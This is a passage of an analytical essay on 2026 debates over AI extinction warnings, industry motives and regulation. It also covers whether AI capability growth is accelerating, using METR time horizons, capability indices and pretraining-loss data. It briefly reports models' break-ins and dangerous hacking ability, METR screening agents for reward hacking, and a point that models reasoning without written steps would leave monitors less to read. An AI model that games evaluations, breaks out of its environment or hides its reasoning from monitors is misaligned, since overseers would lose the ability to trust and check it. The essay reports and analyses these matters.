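Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the concern much more completely. He said in an interview that predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years are irresponsible and not based on science (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). He put the chance at 0% and said the AI leaders who warn about it "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He wants the US to move "as fast as we can", but added that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*).

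Huang was less categorical in August, when he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Dina (2026) presents both statements in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. The earlier remark is easier to defend. A probability of exactly zero would require a reason why no sequence of events could lead to extinction by 2030, and researchers who can't predict how a model will generalize don't have one. Extinction by that date is also the most extreme version of the concern, so a person could agree with Huang that it won't happen and still think that models are improving faster than anyone can secure them.

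### Regulatory capture and the head of the leading company

A more careful version of the suspicion about ulterior motives is the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve the industry instead. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, used the term for Amodei's November plan.

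Rules can favour a large company even if they apply equally to everyone. Suppose that testing and audits cost every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion, but half for a start-up with $100 million. The large company may gain more than it pays, because the rule removes competitors.

Sacks had made a related complaint in October about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". More companies could cross a fixed threshold over time because computing gets cheaper. If its price halves every two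 years, a training run that costs $50 million today will cost about $6 million in six years. This is a good objection to a fixed threshold, but legislators could answer it by raising the threshold as the frontier moves.

In September, Trump's former AI czar told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his reply that companies worried about superintelligence could simply "agree not to build it". He refused to suspend antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed an approval process for new models that would override product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. In *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he told CBS News that the fears were "becoming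 a panic".

Developers reply that a company that slows down alone loses its place to one that doesn't, so the danger hardly falls. Another weakness of liability is that, while it works well for harms a company can pay for, no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Sacks is right, though, that the leading companies could do more without any new law.

Karpf has a similar suspicion but comes from the opposite political direction and wants more government enforcement. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere and has a conscience, but thinks the concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". At the time, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf wrote that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic went public on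 November 19 in the largest initial offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Karpf mainly objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way. A general slowdown does tend to help whichever company is ahead when it starts. But Altman and Elon Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, and companies that are behind have less to gain from preserving the current ranking. They could still benefit from rules that keep newcomers out.

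Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with access like an employee's, and compares them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and imposes heavy fines on those that refuse. Anthropic's entry-level salaries are around $400,000, so an evaluator who earns a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for a job there. Paying evaluators the same would mean taking money from funders with a stake in the company. Karpf expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

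Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the evaluator Amodei suggested, has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. Anthropic's redactions in METR's November report somewhat support that worry. Amodei's November plan would require embedded evaluators by law, which addresses Karpf's point about compulsion but doesn't settle who pays them. Karpf would rather the industry not draft the rules at all, and cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's view that the agency could already hold AI companies liable much more aggressively.

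### What the warnings have cost the companies

A company that is only pretending to be concerned is unlikely to make large sacrifices, so it helps to look at which of the developers' actions required them to give something up.

AI developers lose little by publishing essays and open letters, which may even help them recruit staff and persuade investors that their product is powerful. They also lose little by proposing laws until a legislature passes them. The November lawsuit against the leading companies has made such statements somewhat riskier, since the plaintiffs cite executives' own warnings.

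Pausing reinforcement learning in July did hurt OpenAI. Its August limits on Astra hurt it less, because researchers shifted most of the computing power to other models. Anthropic's embedded evaluators have now begun work. The company loses some secrecy by having them, though it agreed to them voluntarily. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can't easily check how much it would otherwise have earned.

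Some acts point the other way. Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). It also went ahead with the share sale, and neither company has stopped building stronger models. They made real sacrifices, but small ones compared with what they would lose in a long slowdown. This record is consistent with believing in the danger but being unwilling to lose the race over it, which is close to how Karpf describes Amodei.

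None of this establishes whether the danger is real. The charge of self-interest can mean that developers don't believe their own warnings, or that they would benefit from the remedies they propose, but neither would make the warnings false. A tobacco company that lobbied for a rule harmful to its rivals could still be right that smoking causes cancer. Likewise, pointing out that Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown does not refute Huang.

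A company's motives matter when people have to take its word for something, so Anthropic's account of how much its models speed up its research, which depends largely on internal data, deserves some suspicion. The UK institute's tests, the break-in at Hugging Face and VulnCheck's count of unpatched flaws don't depend on trusting Amodei. Discarding everything the companies say about themselves would remove much of the evidence that AI is accelerating its own development, but leave a good part of the case that safety methods and defences are lagging.

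### The researcher who resigned

Other critics believe the warnings and think the companies are ignoring them. In early September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on AI research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a public message that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible.

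His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Amodei published his call for a slowdown only days later, as Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) noted. The timing doesn't show that the posts prompted the call, and Amodei wrote that he had become convinced over several months.

Two people still at Anthropic then agreed with parts of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thinks companies keep building because of commercial pressure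 and fear of less responsible competitors.

These statements are strong evidence that the concern inside Anthropic is sincere, since employees had little to gain from making them weeks before a share sale. They are weaker evidence about the size of the danger, because Anthropic attracts people who were already worried about AI, and agreement among its senior staff is partly a result of who joined. Hubinger's figure is a guess, but it is not far from the guesses of people outside the company. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question mentioned losing control of advanced AI.

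Coxon's complaint about conduct is easier to check. Both companies paused some training or testing while they investigated their models' break-ins. But OpenAI told reporters that it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on August 28, only three weeks after it restricted Astra over signs of dangerous hacking ability. Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more capable models mostly follow users' intentions better, but they accept that such models can do more harm when they go wrong. Anthropic says it will "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

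### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On November 12 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits took the same complaint to court. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

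A company that calls its own product a possible threat to humanity can't easily dismiss the threat as imaginary when plaintiffs raise it. But the warnings concern what future models might do, and the court would also hear the executives' claim that careful development can keep the risk very small. The case may lead executives to say less about danger in public, which would leave everyone else worse informed.

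Amodei answers calls to stop AI development by arguing that a halt would be neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks it would mean giving up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he believes people can build AI safely.

### Why people who fear the race stay in it

Amodei justifies building frontier models at all with what he calls a "Race to the Top". He thinks the risk from AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models. A company that does these things well can publish its methods for others to use. It also puts pressure on competitors that want to hire the same people. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. Customers and journalists sometimes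 have a similar influence.

He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, which is roughly how Coxon describes Anthropic's thinking. The distinction matters because that reasoning is self-defeating when several companies adopt it. If each believes it is the most responsible, which can be true of at most one, each has a reason to go faster.

Amodei admits a problem with his own version. A company influences the others more when it is in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Whether Anthropic has made the world safer therefore depends on two opposing effects. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would have been 20% without the company, and the spread of its good practices cuts that by a quarter, to 15%. But competition with it also brings dangerous models forward, leaving less time for safety work, which raises the risk by a third,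 back to 20%. With the effects this evenly matched, a slight change in either would determine whether founding Anthropic was a good idea or a mistake.

Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, despite what he calls many mistakes. In its favour, the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence has since recommended steps like the embedded evaluators that Anthropic accepted first. But much of the speed that now worries Amodei comes from a race in which his company was the front-runner. The argument from influence also weakens as the field accelerates, because good practices need time to spread and competitors can match a more capable model within months.

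He writes that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". That condition is hard to meet. Hubinger can say that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence without meeting it, because a problem may be solvable even if nobody yet knows how to solve it. Now that Anthropic has dropped its earlier pledge to halt, the decision depends on what its leaders believe.

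## Is capability growth accelerating?

Much of the developers' case, including the argument that good practices have less time to spread, depends on progress speeding up. Amodei dates a drastic acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026. Researchers can check whether progress is accelerating by measuring the length of task a model can finish, its combined score on many benchmarks, and how well it predicts text.

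When AI developers say that capability growth is accelerating, they mean that the growth rate itself has risen. Something that doubles every seven months adds more each year than it did the year before, but its growth rate is constant, so it isn't accelerating in this sense. On a logarithmic chart, where every doubling takes up the same height, a constant growth rate makes a straight line and a rising one bends the line upwards. Whether the line bends depends partly on the scale used to measure capability, because capability has no natural unit. People can usually agree that one model is better than another, but they have no obvious way to say that the gap between two models is twice the gap between two others.

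### Time horizons

METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete, using human working time as the unit. It hires professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and takes the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR checks the attempts for reward hacking and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task, *t*:

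*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The number *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. For an agent with a four-hour horizon and *b* = 1, the curve gives a 33% chance of success on an eight-hour task and an 80% chance on a one-hour task.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about four hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

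In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which multiplies them by about 3.3 a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January with a larger set of tasks, found that horizons had doubled roughly every four months for models released since 2023, which multiplies them by about 8 a year. The yearly growth in the last column is calculated from the doubling times on the new tasks.

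| Models in the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR rounds 196 days up to seven months, which is why the first row is slightly above 3.3. It also kept its old estimates for the models before 2023, so the first row mixes the two sets of tasks.

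Each later starting point gives faster growth, as we would expect if growth has accelerated. But METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 also fell from 165 to 131 days just because it changed the tasks, with mostly the same models. On the new tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for the newer GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement, but a trend this sensitive to the choice of tasks can't support a precise growth rate.

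The scale may also exaggerate the acceleration. To fit its curve, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks should be as hard as going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere, which makes the first of those jumps much easier than the second.

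Models crossed the easy stretch just when the trend seemed to speed up. On METR's new tasks, the GPT-4 versions of 2023 had horizons of about three and a half minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, had a horizon of one hour. Horizons could grow quickly in those two years without a matching gain in ability. But they kept growing quickly afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reached 320 minutes. That is 5.3 times Sonnet 3.7's horizon nine months earlier, a doubling time of less than four months. Two models with wide error margins are too few to establish a trend, but the easy stretch can't fully explain the fast growth.

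Errors in the human times affect the doubling time much less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for METR having timed few people on each task, ignored failed attempts and sometimes had to guess. A consistent error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every horizon is also 2.3 times as long, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. That could happen if METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks, which the author could not check without more of METR's data.

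A more serious problem is that METR has been running out of tasks hard enough to test new models. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for just 5 of them. When a model succeeds at almost everything, a handful of failures determine where the curve crosses 50%. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, a gap that models would need more than a year to cover even if their horizons doubled every four months. In January she had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she already thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated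 AI capabilities (again)*).

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The January tasks can therefore support the claim that growth sped up between 2023 and early 2026, but they can't establish whether it sped up again in the summer, the period Amodei was describing.

METR published new measurements on November 20 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title includes the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The report adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some capabilities are still improving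 exponentially. A continuing exponential trend means very fast progress, but not a new acceleration.

### Combining many benchmarks

A capabilities index gets around the shortage of hard tasks by joining many benchmarks together. Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

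score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))).

A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best fit all the known scores at once. Pupils who sat different exams can be compared in much the same way, if enough of them sat more than one. Once every new model passes an old benchmark, that benchmark stops affecting the comparison between new models, which then depends on harder benchmarks.

The disadvantage is that distances on the scale depend on the benchmarks' estimated difficulties. If only a few weak models took both of two benchmarks, and they failed nearly everything on the harder one, their scores provide little information about how much harder it is. The estimated distances between strong models then depend largely on the statistician's assumptions, and changing those assumptions can turn a bend in the trend into a straight line.

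Epoch AI tested four measures of AI progress for acceleration since 2023 and found strong evidence of it in three: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

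This acceleration began in 2024 with the first reasoning models, and it came from a new way of training and using models. AI agents were then too weak to help researchers much. The ECI can show that progress sped up, but to show that AI's own contribution to research is speeding up progress, we would need a second acceleration, or at least evidence from inside an AI company.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

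METR got such access between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing, staffing and AI use, and about fifteen interviews with employees. METR's staff examined records and did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public.

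Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the ECI (the AECI). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If that is right, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at the old rate. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the other assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed among the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives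 fitted the data about equally well.

The figure also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR offers two explanations, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would not affect Anthropic's figure.

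A larger model can also produce a jump that looks like faster growth. For example, if an index normally rises 15 points a year and the release of an unusually large model adds 10 points at once, the index gains 25 points that year. Growth appears to be 1.7 times as fast, but then returns to 15 points a year. METR thinks the scores of newer unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit a jump at Claude Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, which is still an acceleration but a smaller one than METR's main estimate.

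Another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, raised a more fundamental objection in November in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The industry's best ECI score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, entirely because of OpenAI's models. Scores for Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. The industry as a whole has therefore sped up only once, and is not moving at four times its original pace. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. Nobody attributes the 2024 change to AI agents, so it is odd to attribute Anthropic's very similar change to them.

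This explains very well why the estimate shrinks to 1.4 when METR counts every company. It also partly agrees with METR, which thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But METR disagrees about what happened next, and guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes this.

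On a simple reading, 80% of a doubling means that AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. Applying the same share to the industry-wide figure of 1.4 gives about 1.3. Kwa's estimate of how much faster people worked in July implied about 1.4. The evidence from how people work therefore roughly agrees with the evidence from model scores, but neither strongly supports the other, because both ranges are wide and the 80% is a subjective judgement. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff polled informally on Slack put their own speed-up from AI at about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

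Readers can't check the 80% because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That reason is plausible, and a company afraid of a race has some duty not to speed up its rivals. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubling probably deserves some weight from outsiders because METR saw more than it could publish, but less than it would if the data were open.

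### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Whether AI speeds up research by slightly less or slightly more than a factor of two matters in practice, because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company publishes risk reports in which it assesses whether it has reached that threshold. According to Brinsa, the August report described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of Anthropic's research.

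In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since the measurement isn't precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

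METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

In May, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, saying it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, although earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get reliable answers to such questions. Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

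On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. The policy applies if a speed-up is observed or expected, and Anthropic said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". The announcement commits the company to treating acceleration as real, but it adds little evidence beyond METR's assessment because it rests on a forecast and on the same internal record.

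### What scaling laws predict about loss

Another weakness of benchmarks is that developers train models on similar tasks, and combining benchmarks into an index doesn't fix this. Pretraining loss avoids much of this problem. Developers measure it on unseen text before reinforcement learning begins, so a late start on reinforcement learning can't explain a sudden drop in this loss. Pretraining loss also has a well-studied relationship with compute, and that relationship predicts a slowdown.

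A common form of the scaling law is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*C*^*a*.

*L* is the loss and *C* is the compute. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure which name a novelist will choose for a new character. The rest, *A*/*C*^*a*, is the reducible loss, and the exponent *a* determines how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

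In their 2020 paper, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. They used a simpler formula that omits *E* and so treats all the loss as reducible. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. If the loss starts at 1, three successive tenfold increases take it to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71, which are cuts of 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09. A company that multiplies its compute by ten every two years therefore gets a slightly smaller reduction in loss each time, even though it spends far more.

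Researchers can do better than the formula by using the compute better. The 2020 paper had recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the network. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that network and text should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times for a tenfold increase in compute. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's Gopher, which was four times as large and had been trained with about the same compute on much less text.

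Hoffmann and colleagues also gave network size and text separate terms:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the size of the network and *D* is the number of tokens. The fitted exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, imply that ten times the compute, divided well between them, cuts the reducible loss by about 30%. Part of the difference between this figure and 11% comes from subtracting *E* first, which leaves a smaller amount to reduce. A discovery like Chinchilla's lowers the loss once for everyone who adopts it, but the improvements from adding compute still diminish.

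### OpenAI's curve bends the other way

On November 22 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of code from its codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%. At the new rate, OpenAI's loss falls further in nine months than it did in the whole earlier period.

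More chips alone can't account for this. Under the scaling law, the speed at which loss falls is proportional to the number of powers of ten by which compute grows each year. A company that had been multiplying its training compute by ten every two years would have to do so every three and a half months to make loss fall seven times as fast. That would multiply its compute by about 3,000 in a year. Either OpenAI found much better methods, or its training runs had been growing unusually slowly and then caught up.

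In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that the apparent acceleration comes from OpenAI catching up. OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, a model nicknamed Spud arrived, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and used the computing power it had accumulated to train several larger models in quick succession. gw doesn't claim certainty, but considers this the explanation that alternatives must improve on and faults METR for leaving it out.

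Other facts support gw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so progress in that period came mostly from reasoning and reinforcement learning. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025 that scored about the same as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. OpenAI could evidently reach that loss a year earlier if it was willing to train and run a very large network. Also, before June 2026 OpenAI's agents ran for less time than its people worked. The agents can have contributed only modestly to a model that came out in March, because OpenAI designed and trained it even earlier.

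If a stall and a recovery are parts of one process, the average over both is a fairer measure of progress than either slope alone. Across METR's two lines, the average fall from 2022 to late 2026 is roughly 0.045 a year, about twice the slow rate and less than a third of the fast one. The later slope is seven times the earlier one partly because the earlier one was so close to zero.

The data also have problems. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. A change in how models divide text into tokens can also distort the loss. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 150. A model that divides it into 300 tokens has a loss of 0.5 per token, but a model that divides it into 250 longer tokens has a loss of 0.6 per token, even though it predicts the passage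 equally well. OpenAI changed its token system between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz is not sure that the published figures correct for this. If they don't, the early improvement may look smaller than it was. But the change came two years before the bend, so it couldn't have caused the rapid fall in 2026.

On December 4 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve in reply. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, so both companies have improved their pretraining. Their loss levels are not comparable, because loss depends not only on the model but also on the test text and how that text is split into tokens. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. A model can therefore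 improve a great deal at useful work while its loss stays flat, as OpenAI's did from 2023 to 2025.

### Why the measures disagree

All three kinds of measurement show faster growth at some point after 2023. They differ in when it began and how large it was.

| Measure | When growth changed | New rate compared with the old |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons (METR) | No single date; 2023 onwards compared with 2019 onwards | 1.5 times |
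| The industry's best ECI score (nostalgebraist) | Mid-to-late 2024 | About 2 times |
| Anthropic's own index, the AECI (METR) | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss (Cotra and Denain) | February 2026 | 7.1 times |

The dates of the changes are more informative than the last column, which does not rank the measures by importance because a point on the ECI can't be converted into hundredths of a unit of loss. If AI had begun to speed up research everywhere at once, the changes should fall close together, and there should be one in the summer of 2026, when Amodei says progress took off. Instead, they are spread over nearly two years, and most have a more ordinary explanation that accounts for at least part of the change.

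In 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models broke sharply from its earlier trend, but their scores on the ECI and on METR's own index, the MCI, did not. On December 5, METR suggested that this could be because models differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR published the explanation in a research note, which it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports.

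A benchmark score reflects both what a network can do immediately and what it gains by reasoning at length. The older models with flat loss improved mainly in what they gained from reasoning. If newer models improve mainly in what they can do immediately, their scores could stay on the old trend while their loss falls quickly. The British institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra could solve much harder mathematics without written reasoning than any earlier model fits this explanation. If it is right, the fall in loss would be worrying regardless of benchmark scores, because monitors would have less reasoning to read. But METR's explanation is still a hypothesis, and a simpler one is that predicting code better may not translate directly into doing better work.

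### Open-ended work

Nearly all these numbers come from tasks whose answers a program can check. Most of METR's time-horizon tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR compares agents with people who are as new to the task as a freshly hired contractor. Real projects rely on conversations, habits and half-remembered decisions. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Time horizons in other subjects have also grown exponentially, but from very different levels.

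In its November update, METR added tasks that call for judgement and matter for AI research. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

These results show how good models are now, but very little about how fast they are improving. A model that fails at designing tests today might be much closer to succeeding than its predecessor was, or no closer at all. To find out, researchers would have to give the same open-ended tasks to several generations of models and have the same kind of expert judge the results without knowing which model produced them. That takes far more human time than running a benchmark, and METR's November tasks provide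 only the first data points. Until there are more, Amodei can argue that judgement will improve as programming did, and Kapoor can argue that it lags behind, but neither has a trend to cite as evidence.

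## Can developers foresee what the next model will be able to do?

Developers can't foresee the next model's specific abilities from a reliable trend in overall progress alone, because each overall measure averages over many abilities. The clearest example is pretraining loss, which developers can forecast well. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, according to its 2023 technical report. But the loss is an average over all the text in the test sample, and a new ability may affect only a tiny part of that text.

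Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a difficult calculation. A model that can't do the calculation has a loss of 5 on those tokens, which means it assigns the right answer a probability of less than 1%. A later model has a loss of 0.5 on them, which means a probability of about 61%. This improvement lowers the average loss over the whole sample by only 0.0045. The loss curve therefore looks ordinary, even though the model has gone from almost never getting this kind of calculation right to getting it right more than half the time.

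People therefore learn what a model can do mainly by trying it, and that takes time. The faster models improve, the less time people have to explore each one before a stronger one replaces it. An attacker may then find a new ability before anyone has thought to test for it.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

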